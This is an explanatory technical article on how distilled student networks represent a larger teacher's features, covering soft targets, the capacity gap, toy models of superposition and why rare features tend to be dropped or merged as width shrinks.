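# How smaller distilled students represent a larger teacher's features

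## Distillation, features and superposition

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It is usually done to save money, because a student that behaves much like its teacher costs a fraction as much to run. In 2006, Rich Caruana and his collaborators compressed ensembles of models into single small models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generalised the technique and named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Distillation is now commonly used to train language models. Google DeepMind used it to train its Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

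A student has fewer dimensions or fewer layers than its teacher to represent properties of the input with. It may pack the properties its teacher represents closer together, merge related ones, or leave some out.

The difference shows mostly on rare inputs, where an average score can hide it. If legal French makes up one ten-thousandth of a test set, a student could fail on all of it and lose only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, lists rare modes and minority classes among what a student may lose while keeping the teacher's headline score. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a medical case where high overall accuracy masks a consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer. Recommender systems provide direct evidence about distillation. In *Preserving rare-item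 recall under a storage budget* (2026), distilled students ranked items better on average than a model trained without distillation in all seven test settings, but retrieved more of the relevant rare items in only four. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found a similar pattern with pruning (deleting weights) and quantization (storing weights at lower precision), where overall accuracy barely moved but behaviour diverged on a narrow subset of images. Compression may not always harm rare material most, though. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), which covers 11 pruning and quantization methods but not distillation, common knowledge degraded proportionally more than rare knowledge.

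### Soft targets and the distillation loss

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a score, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1; raising it flattens the distribution. Ordinary training compares the model's probabilities with the one token that came next, while distillation compares them with the teacher's whole distribution, the "soft targets". The extra information is in the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a good classifier will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

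Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "She parked the". The teacher's logits are 5 for "car", 2 for "truck" and −1 for "carrot". The student assigns "car" the same probability as the teacher does, but assigns "truck" and "carrot" equal probabilities.

| Token | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 95.0% | 95.0% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
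| truck | 4.7% | 2.5% | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| carrot | 0.2% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

If the next word is in fact "car", ordinary training rates the two models equally, since each gave it 95%. The distillation loss tells them apart. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities $t_i$ and the student's $s_i$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, s) = \sum_i t_i \ln \frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

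This is zero only when the distributions agree. At temperature 1, "car" contributes nothing, "truck" contributes 0.0305 and "carrot" −0.0055, for a total of 0.025. At temperature 3 the total is 0.040. The gradient of the loss with respect to each student logit is $(s_i - t_i)/T$, so a training step at temperature 1 leaves the logit for "car" unchanged, raises the one for "truck" and lowers the one for "carrot". Because the gradients shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by $T^2$ when they combine it with ordinary training on the correct answers.

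The temperature also sets how much weight very unlikely answers get, and the best setting can depend on the student's size. On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that any temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more units in each hidden layer. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better. They take this as a strong hint that when a student is much too small to capture everything, it helps to ignore the answers to which the teacher gives the lowest probability. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues got their best language-model students at temperature 1.

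Many training runs now minimise $(1-\alpha)$ times the ordinary loss plus $\alpha$ times the KL loss. Some reverse the two distributions in the KL, which penalises the student for putting probability where the teacher puts almost none.

Whatever its exact form, the loss is an average over the transfer data, the inputs on which the student imitates the teacher. A student can sometimes learn what those data leave out. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer data, and the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single bias term. The soft targets for the other digits presumably held enough information about which of them look like a 3.

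The distillation objective can also slow a student's learning of things it has room for. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued training it on the same data with and without a teacher. Distillation improved its reasoning but slowed its learning of facts. The student was the same size in both conditions, so lack of room cannot explain the difference. He, Yen and colleagues attribute it to the teacher's uncertainty. On the facts where the teacher's probabilities were most spread out, distillation pushed the student towards the right token about half as hard as ordinary training did.

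### Width and depth

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in terms of a residual stream, a vector for each token that is the running sum of the token's initial embedding and the output of every layer so far. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. Both kinds of layer read from the stream through a linear map and add their result back into it. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no computation itself.

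In an MLP layer, one matrix expands the residual stream's vector into a longer list of numbers, the hidden layer. A non-linear function acts on each of these numbers, or neurons, and a second matrix maps the result back to the stream's size. The hidden layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and "width" can mean either number.

Narrowing the residual stream reduces how much information layers can pass to each other. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth and expect them to be in very high demand, because halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber them by 100 to 1. Narrowing the MLP's hidden layer doesn't change the size of the stream, but gives each layer fewer neurons for computing anything new. Removing layers leaves fewer steps that can build on one another, and extra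 width can't fully make up for a missing step. For example, induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, developed only in models with at least two attention layers.

Real students are smaller than their teachers in different ways. DistilGPT-2 has 6 layers to GPT-2's 12, but both have a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so a narrower stream cannot be the reason if the student lacks one of GPT-2's features. The student language models in *GUIDE* (2025) have fewer layers, narrower residual streams and smaller MLPs than their teacher. The teacher has 36 layers, a residual stream of 3,072 dimensions and MLP hidden layers of 12,288 neurons, while the smallest student has 23 layers, 960 dimensions and 5,760 neurons. Comparing that pair alone could not show which reduction caused a feature to be lost.

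### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for example that a text is in French. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without committing to any. Its working assumption, shared by much of the field, is that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $W_i$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, and its dot product with $W_i$ gives a reading of feature $i$.

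A feature's sparsity is the fraction of inputs on which it is inactive, and its frequency is the fraction on which it is active. Both depend on the data. A feature for legal French, for example, might be active on one token in 100,000 of general web text and on nearly every token in the archive of a Paris court. A feature's importance is how much the training loss rises per unit of squared error in the network's reconstruction of the feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* sets importance by hand in its small artificial networks, as the multiplier $I_i$ in the loss $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $x'_i$ is the network's reconstruction of $x_i$. In a real student, importance depends instead on how much the feature affects the teacher's output probabilities. A rare feature can easily be important if it determines the next token when it is active.

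If a model had at least as many dimensions as features, every feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and a dot product could measure each one exactly. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, the error that one active feature adds to the measurement of another.

For example, three features A, B and C can be represented in a plane by arrows of length 1 that point from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Any two arrows are 120 degrees apart, so their dot product is −½. When only A is active, at strength 1, the activation is the 12 o'clock arrow. Its dot products with the three arrows give readings of 1 for A and −½ for B and C, but the correct readings are 1, 0 and 0. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both errors. When A and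 B are both active at strength 1, their arrows add up to one that points to 2 o'clock, and each feature reads as ½ instead of 1. When all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel, and the network cannot distinguish this input from one with no active features.

Whether superposition is useful depends on how sparse the features are. If three features share a plane and each is independently active on half of all inputs, two or more are active together on half of all inputs. If each is active on 1% of inputs, this happens on about 0.03%. A layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has room for far more features than a plane, because many directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another.

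Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one. The teacher in distillation is a real large network, but it differs from the imagined one because it probably has features in superposition too, and its outputs already contain the effects of its own interference.

### Packed, merged or dropped

A teacher might represent "French text" and "legal French" as separate features. To find out how the student represents them, a researcher could record its activations on many passages, then fit one linear read-out (a direction and a threshold) to distinguish legal French from non-French text and another to distinguish legal French from other French.

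Legal French is *packed* if both tasks succeed but with more interference than in the teacher. A French contract might give a reading of 0.8 where the teacher's is 1, and a French recipe might weakly activate the feature, but the two features can still be recovered separately. Legal French is *merged* if the read-out can separate a French contract from an English one but not from a French recipe, because both French passages activate the same direction. It is *dropped* if both tasks fail. Nothing in the student's activations then marks the contract as legal French, or even as French. This might happen in a very small student whose transfer data is almost entirely English.

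Because legal French is a kind of French, a student that keeps "French text" and loses only the legal distinction counts as merged here. This classification also depends on the read-out. A linear read-out can miss information that the student stores nonlinearly, and it can find information that the student never uses.

A student may also produce the teacher's output in a different way. If the teacher uses a "legal French" feature to predict the next word of a judgment, the student might instead use individual words such as *tribunal* and *arrêt*. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) found an attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated items in a number sequence, but found no counterpart in DistilGPT-2. DistilGPT-2 still completes the sequences, but with less confidence. It typically favours the right number over the last one in the list by a factor of about 40, compared with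 about 450 for GPT-2. A missing match between teacher and student is therefore a reason to look further, but doesn't by itself show that the student has lost the feature.

### The capacity gap

Larger teachers are usually more accurate, but they sometimes produce worse students, an effect called the capacity gap. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained the same 18-layer image classifier from three teachers. As the teacher's error fell from 30.24% to 26.70% and then 23.85%, the student's rose from 30.57% to 30.79% and 30.95%. They attribute this to mismatched capacity, meaning that the small network cannot mimic the large one. The differences are small, and the imitation losses in the same experiment only partly fit this explanation, since the loss was highest for the smallest teacher when distillation ran to the end of training.

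Busbridge and colleagues found the gap again in language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The KL divergence between student and teacher grew as the teacher improved, until the student could no longer benefit from the improvement. They call it a gap in *learning* capacity, which includes both what the network could represent in principle and how well training can optimise it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, attribute the problem to the soft targets. Larger teachers tend to give the wrong answers more similar probabilities, as if "truck" and "carrot" were equally likely in the example above, and increasing those differences made larger teachers more useful. If they are right, part of the gap has little to do with how much the student can represent.

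Researchers disagree about how much the capacity gap matters in practice. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter student from teachers that had trained on 300 billion tokens. Compared with having no teacher, teachers of 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters improved its benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, 3.5% and 2.8% respectively. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small students may learn better from the written-out reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from that of a 72-billion-parameter one. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, revisited that experiment and found that distillation had made the students worse than before in most configurations. On tasks where distillation did help, they saw signs of a capacity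 gap in eight of eleven cases when the teachers differed in size, and in two of ten when the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning. When one teacher was much better than the other at the task, its students performed better or about as well.

In other fields the gap can be absent or temporary. In *TESSERA v2* (2026), Earth-observation students of a fixed size improved steadily as the teacher grew from 500 million to 2 billion parameters. In the image experiments of *Implicit Neural Representation Facilitates Unified Universal Vision Encoding* (2026), the larger teacher's student at first did worse on standard tests than the smaller teacher's. It took up to 40 passes through the data to overtake it, so the result of a shorter run would have looked like a shortage of capacity.

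## Which features the toy model keeps, shares or drops

To predict which features a student will lose, it helps to start from a case where the features are known and the best arrangement can be calculated. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues built one. Their network takes a list of $n$ feature values, $x$, compresses it to $m$ numbers, and reconstructs the list from those:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

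The matrix $W$ has one column per feature, and the column $W_i$ is that feature's direction in the $m$-dimensional space. Multiplying by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of $h$ with every direction, just as with the three arrows on the clock face. The model then adds a bias $b_i$ to each reading and applies a ReLU. A positive bias can fill in the average value of a feature that has no direction, and a negative one sets small false readings to zero. The length of $W_i$ is close to 1 if the network represents feature $i$ and close to 0 if it doesn't.

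Each $x_i$ is zero on a fraction $S_i$ of inputs, independently of the others, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Training minimises the importance-weighted squared error. If $x$ stands for the teacher's features and $m$ for the student's width, the trained $W$ is a prediction of how the student represents those features. A feature is dropped if its column in $W$ is zero, packed if it overlaps others but still comes out of the ReLU mostly intact, and has a dedicated dimension if it is at right angles to all the others.

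### Linear networks, dense features and the phase diagram

Without the ReLU, superposition is never worthwhile. The best linear network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. If two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, then $h = x_i - x_j$, so the reading of $i$ is wrong by $x_j$ whenever $j$ is active, and the reading of $j$ is wrong by $x_i$ whenever $i$ is active. For two features of equal importance and frequency, the resulting loss is exactly twice the loss from keeping one and dropping the other. Making the features rarer lowers both losses by the same factor, so dropping one is still better.

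With the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues found the same behaviour only when the features were dense. They gave a network 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network kept only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, first as opposed pairs, in which one direction is the exact negative of the other, and later in more crowded arrangements. The less important features were the first to share dimensions. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

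To see where the changes happen, they reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10 and the frequency of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting map resembles a phase diagram in physics, with regions where the network drops the second feature, shares the dimension between the two, or gives the whole dimension to the second. The boundaries are fairly sharp because the best configuration changes where the losses of two configurations cross.

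With a third feature and a second dimension, the network can put the new feature in an opposed pair with one of the others, or it can now pair the other two and give the new one its own dimension. Raising the importance of one feature can therefore increase the interference between two others that haven't changed.

### Two features in one dimension

The losses in the smallest case follow from the model's definitions, without training. Let features $i$ and $j$ have frequencies $p$ and $q$ and importances $I_i$ and $I_j$.

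Suppose first that they share the dimension, with $W = [1, -1]$ and zero biases. The network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j)$ for $i$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)$ for $j$. If only one of them is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the stronger one comes out too low by the value of the weaker one, and the weaker one comes out as zero. Both errors therefore equal the smaller of the two values. For two independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average square of the smaller is 1/6. Both features are active on a fraction $pq$ of inputs, so the cost of sharing is

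$$\frac{pq\,(I_i + I_j)}{6}.$$

Now suppose that the network drops $j$ and gives $i$ the whole dimension. Feature $i$ has no error. The best the network can do for $j$ is to output its average value, $q/2$, every time, which leaves an error equal to the variance of $x_j$. The average of $x_j^2$ is $q/3$, so the cost of dropping $j$ is

$$I_j\left(\frac{q}{3} - \frac{q^2}{4}\right).$$

When the two features have equal importance (taken as 1) and both have frequency $p$, sharing gives a loss of $p^2/3$ and dropping gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing gives the lower loss when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. At a frequency of 1%, its loss is about a hundred times smaller.

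When the importances differ, a third option also matters, which is to drop $i$ and give the dimension to $j$. For features of equal frequency, the table gives the range of $I_j/I_i$ in which sharing has the lowest loss of the three options. Below that range, dropping $j$ gives the lowest loss, and above it, dropping $i$ does.

| Frequency of both features | Sharing is cheapest when $I_j/I_i$ is between |
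|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 and 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.24 and 4.2 |
| 10% | 0.057 and 17.5 |
| 1% | 0.005 and 198 |

Below a frequency of 16%, sharing is the cheapest option over the whole range of importances that Elhage and colleagues tested.

The exact boundaries depend on how the features are distributed, so they shouldn't be taken too seriously. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the same case with features that are either off or fully on. When both are on, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. This error is larger than in the graded case, where the stronger feature partly survives. Sharing then has an expected error of $2p^2$. Dropping one feature has an expected error of $p$ if the network always outputs zero for it, so sharing is better below a frequency of 1/2. If the network outputs the feature's average instead, the expected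 error from dropping it is $p(1-p)$ and the threshold falls to 1/3.

There may also be better configurations than the three in the table. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. He found that the best weights can shift continuously as sparsity changes, and that there is a further "confused feature" phase, in which both features point the same way with weights of about $1/\sqrt{2}$. The network then outputs the average of the two values for both features, so they are merged in the sense used here, although they are unrelated. This phase appears when the features are dense and both are important. For equal importances and frequencies, its loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, exactly the same as the loss from dropping one feature with the best bias. So in the dense region of the diagram, where sharing adds too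 much loss, merging the two features does about as well as dropping one.

The ReLU also affects measurements of what a network has stored. For the opposed pair of on/off features, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear estimate of either feature from $h$ explains only half of its variance, no matter how sparse the features are. With a ReLU, the explained share is $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is 99% at a frequency of 1%. Someone relying on linear regression would conclude that the network had half lost both features. A linear read-out with a threshold would avoid this error, since $h$ is well above zero whenever feature $i$ is active alone.

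### Overall sparsity and relative rarity

Now make $j$ much rarer than $i$. For very small $q$, the condition for sharing to beat dropping $j$ becomes

$$\frac{I_j}{I_i} > \frac{p}{2-p},$$

and $q$ has vanished from it. Both costs arise only on inputs where $j$ is active, so making $j$ a hundred times rarer divides both by about a hundred. If $i$ is active on 1% of inputs, $j$ should share its dimension as long as it is at least 0.5% as important, whether $j$ turns up once in a hundred inputs or once in a million.

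In this result, rare features avoid being dropped only because there is a free place opposite $i$. A single dimension has only two places, one at each end. If there are three features, all rare, the network can store two of them as an opposed pair with very little loss, so almost all the loss comes from the one it drops. That loss is about $I q/3$, so the network should drop the feature with the smallest product of frequency and importance.

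For example, let A be active on 1% of inputs, B on 0.1% and C on 0.01%, with importances of 1, 1 and 5. Multiplying frequency by importance gives 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0005. The network should drop C, even though C is the most important when active. C would need an importance of more than about 10 to replace B. This too is a calculation from the model's definitions, and it assumes the loss weights inputs by how often they occur, as an ordinary training loss does.

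With more dimensions, the number of features a network can store isn't fixed. In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ directions can be arranged so that no two point even slightly towards each other, but a network can store more features than that if some of their directions overlap positively. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network with 32 features and 8 dimensions, where each feature was active on 5% of inputs and was 0.9 times as important as the one before. The network kept 22 features, six more than the 16 that fit in opposed pairs, and dropped the ten least important.

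Positive overlap brings a new kind of error, because the ReLU removes only negative readings. For rare features, most inputs that contain anything at all contain just one active feature. Elhage and colleagues write out the loss on such inputs for features of equal frequency. If each feature $i$ has its own frequency $p_i$ and the biases are zero, the same expression becomes

$$\frac{1}{3}\left[\sum_i p_i I_i \left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_i I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2\right].$$

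The first sum is the error on the active feature, which the network removes by storing that feature. The second sum is the false readings that the active feature produces in the outputs of inactive features. In both sums, the frequency is that of the active feature. The gain from storing $j$ therefore shrinks as $j$ becomes rarer, but the false readings in $j$'s own output do not, because they depend on how often its *neighbours* are active.

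Five equally important features can be arranged in a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Each has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an overlap of 0.31, which squares to about 0.095. If four of the features have frequency $p$ and the fifth has frequency $q$, storing the fifth removes an error of about $q/3$ but adds an error of about $0.19(p+q)/3$ from false readings. Storing it therefore increases the total error once $q$ falls below about $0.24p$, assuming the other directions stay where they are and the biases are zero.

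A real network can move the directions and adjust the biases, so the actual threshold will differ, but Elhage and colleagues saw this kind of loss in training. They started with five features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, whose directions formed a pentagon. The other four directions moved away from one feature when it was made more frequent and closer to it when it was made rarer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed. The other four directions formed two opposed pairs, and the rare feature's direction shrank to zero.

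Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found the same preference in much larger toy models, with 10,000 equally important features whose frequencies fell off gradually. When a network had too few dimensions for all of them, the more frequent features were more likely to get a direction and took up more of the space. The paper also explains why a network with sparse features should never stop at one feature per dimension. Adding a feature opposite an existing one reduces error in proportion to the new feature's frequency. It adds error only when both are active, and for independent features that added error is proportional to the product of their frequencies.

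The network can therefore store more features when all of them become rarer, because they interfere with each other less often, but it is more likely to leave out a feature that becomes rarer on its own. A student trained on text with thousands of rare features might have room for most of them and still drop the rarest, unless those are important enough to make up for their rarity.

### Dividing up the dimensions

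Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of a feature, the fraction of a dimension it takes up, as

$$C_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\|W_i\|^4 + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\|W_i\|$ is the length of $W_i$. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality". A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. In an opposed pair of unit length, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1 + 1$, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2. For the three arrows on the clock face it is $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$, and for a regular pentagon it is 2/5.

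In each of these cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that they can never add up to more. A feature's capacity is the square of its own entry in its list of dot products with all $n$ features, after the list is scaled to length 1. All these lists lie in a subspace of at most $m$ dimensions. The $i$th entry of a unit vector in that subspace can't be larger than the length of the projection of the $i$th coordinate unit vector onto the subspace. The squares of these projection lengths add up to the subspace's dimension, so the capacities add up to at most $m$.

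When the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy model collapsed, the features' total dimensionality stayed at 2. Four features went from 2/5 of a dimension to 1/2 each, and the rare one went from 2/5 to 0.

The capacity budget also helps explain why so many features have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose that more capacity never increases the loss and that the network can divide capacity in any way that respects the limits. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for feature A than for feature B, then moving some from B to A improves the network. At the optimum no such move is left, so all features with a capacity between 0 and 1 must have the same marginal return, which is the reduction in loss from a little more capacity. Features whose marginal return is still above that level at a capacity of 1 stay there because they can't use any more, and features whose marginal return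 is below it even at 0 get no capacity.

This leaves a middle group of features that share dimensions, provided that returns on capacity diminish. If each piece of capacity given to a feature makes the next piece more valuable, an even split between two features is unstable, because moving a little capacity from one to the other makes it more worthwhile to move more. Every feature then ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1, and there is no superposition. Scherlis and colleagues find that sparse features have diminishing returns and dense features have increasing returns.

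They calculate the boundary in a different toy model, which computes a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, instead of reconstructing each feature. A feature's importance is its weight $v_i$. Sharing can be optimal only if the kurtosis $k$ is above 3. Kurtosis is the average of $x_i^4$ after the feature is scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. For features whose active values are spread evenly around zero, $k$ is $9/(5p)$, where $p$ is how often the feature is active. The condition therefore holds when $p$ is below 60%, close to the 57% from the two-feature calculation.

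Their formulas also show that the middle group grows as features become sparser. In one example, the model has six features and three dimensions, and five of the features have an importance of 1. If each feature is active 30% of the time, the sixth shares dimensions when its importance is between 0.53 and 1.56. At 5%, that range widens to between 0.09 and 2.3. All features in this model have the same distribution, so the result applies to overall sparsity, not to a single feature that is rarer than the rest.

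The two kinds of model differed in detail when trained. In Elhage and colleagues' model, capacities often stuck near 1/2, as expected from opposed pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could keep sharing a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. That fits the two-feature calculation, in which a feature active on 1% of inputs has to be almost 200 times as important as its partner before giving it its own dimension is worth losing the partner. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, capacity changed more smoothly and important features got their own dimensions sooner. Both models have dropped, shared and dedicated features, but the point at which a feature moves from one group to another depends on what the network has to do with it.

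Capacity also doesn't measure how accurately a network can recover a feature. Each feature in an opposed pair has a capacity of 1/2, whether the two are active together on half of all inputs or almost never.

### From the toy model to a student

The toy model receives the features as input and has to reproduce all of them. Applying it to distillation assumes that the teacher's features are a fixed list that the student must represent as well as it can. But a student only has to match the teacher's outputs, and it may do so with different features, as DistilGPT-2 seems to have done with number sequences. If the assumption holds, the relevant frequencies are those in the transfer data. Suppose legal French makes up 1% of the teacher's training text and 0.001% of the transfer data. The theory then predicts that a student could drop the legal French feature even if a student of the same width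 trained on the teacher's own mix of text would keep it. The model also treats features as independent, but legal French and French text are clearly correlated. Correlated features can share a direction with less reconstruction error, and they need separate treatment.

The second assumption is that the layer's width limits the student. The best match for $m$ is the width of the residual stream, because the toy model's compressed layer is linear and has no neurons of its own. The MLP's hidden layer is a weaker match because it has to compute new features as well as store them, and computing can take more width. Shi and colleagues describe a result that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. A student with fewer layers than its teacher can also lose a feature, however wide the student is.

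The calculations describe the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. McGrath found that the two-feature loss can have two separate minima, and that near a phase boundary the better one can be much harder to reach from a random start. Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best, even with a handful of features in two dimensions.

Features can also appear to share dimensions because training was too short, and this affects rare features most. Bal trained toy networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition when each was active on 5% of inputs, and about 82% when each was active on 1%. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so its direction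 takes longer to settle.

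## What happens to rare features as a network gets narrower

A language model may have many thousands of features, and their frequencies differ enormously. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied such cases in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* by training the toy model on up to 10,240 features and varying its width $m$ from 8 to 1,024 dimensions. All features were equally important and differed only in frequency. In most experiments, one feature was active per input on average, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Narrowing the networks either removed the rarest features or made every feature noisier, depending on how the networks were trained.

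### Weak superposition

In weak superposition, the network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions. The most frequent features get directions that hardly interfere with each other, and the network drops the rest. The average square of a strength between 0 and 2 is 4/3, so if the network keeps the $r$ most frequent features, its loss is

$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i=r+1}^{n} p_i,$$

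where $p_i$ is the frequency of the $i$th most frequent feature. The trained networks came close to this formula. Their losses were slightly higher, because they didn't keep exactly the most frequent features.

How much a wider network helps depends on how common the dropped features are. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the network's width. With $\alpha = 1.2$, quadrupling the width lowers the loss by only about a quarter.

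Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already predicted in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that smaller networks would lack the most rarely used knowledge and skills. They divide what a network learns into discrete pieces called quanta. If each quantum takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ of them, and it should learn the ones it uses most often. The loss then depends on the total frequency of the quanta it doesn't learn, as in weak superposition.

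Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial subtasks that occurred at different frequencies, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, though the random starting weights may have influenced which ones. Language models fit the idea less well. In the Pythia family, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several quanta.

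### Strong superposition and the Welch bound

In strong superposition, every feature has a direction with a length close to 1, and the loss comes from overlaps. For inputs with exactly one active feature, Liu and colleagues write the loss as

$$L = \sum_i p_i \left\langle \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(v\,W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2 + \left(\mathrm{ReLU}(v\|W_i\|^2 + b_i) - v\right)^2 \right\rangle_v,$$

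where the angle brackets average over the strength $v$ of the active feature. This is the earlier loss for such inputs with the biases included, and the false readings (the inner sum) grow with the square of the overlaps.

Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. Take $\nu$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions and put all their dot products in a square table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to $\nu$. At most $m$ of the eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $\nu^2/m$, which is therefore also the least that the squared entries of the table can add up to. Subtracting the $\nu$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives the Welch bound:

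$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}.$$

The mean squared overlap between feature directions has a lower bound, and the largest overlap must be at least the square root of that bound. When there are many more features than dimensions, the bound approaches $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, which corresponds to a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the trained directions come close to the bound, the loss should be roughly proportional to $1/m$, an exponent of 1, however the feature frequencies are distributed. In the largest toy models, Liu and colleagues fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions.

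Rare features were still represented less well than frequent ones. The frequent features had vectors slightly longer than 1 that were nearly perpendicular to each other, with a mean squared overlap close to the Welch bound. This group contained up to about $m^2/2$ features, which is also roughly the maximum number of directions that can all be at equal angles to one another. The remaining, rarer features had vectors slightly shorter than 1 that overlapped more. In some networks, their mean squared overlap was close to 1 and barely fell as the width grew, so these features were nearly merged even though they had nothing in common except their rarity.

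When frequencies were very uneven ($\alpha$ above about 1.5), the loss fell faster than $1/m$, roughly as $1/m^{2(\alpha-1)}$. Liu and colleagues found this rule by experiment and cannot derive where the change occurs. They also think the division into two groups is too simple, and that features probably get gradually less space as they become rarer.

### From 1,024 dimensions to 256

Suppose there are 50,000 features, the $i$-th with frequency proportional to $1/i$, and that the teacher's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and the student's has 256. If both behave like the toy model, the formulas above give the following.

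| | Teacher, width 1,024 | Student, width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak superposition** | | |
| Features represented | 1,024 | 256 |
| Share of all feature activations lost | 34% | 46% |
| **Strong superposition** | | |
| Features represented | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Mean squared overlap (Welch bound) | 0.00096 | 0.0039 |
| Typical overlap | 0.031 | 0.062 |

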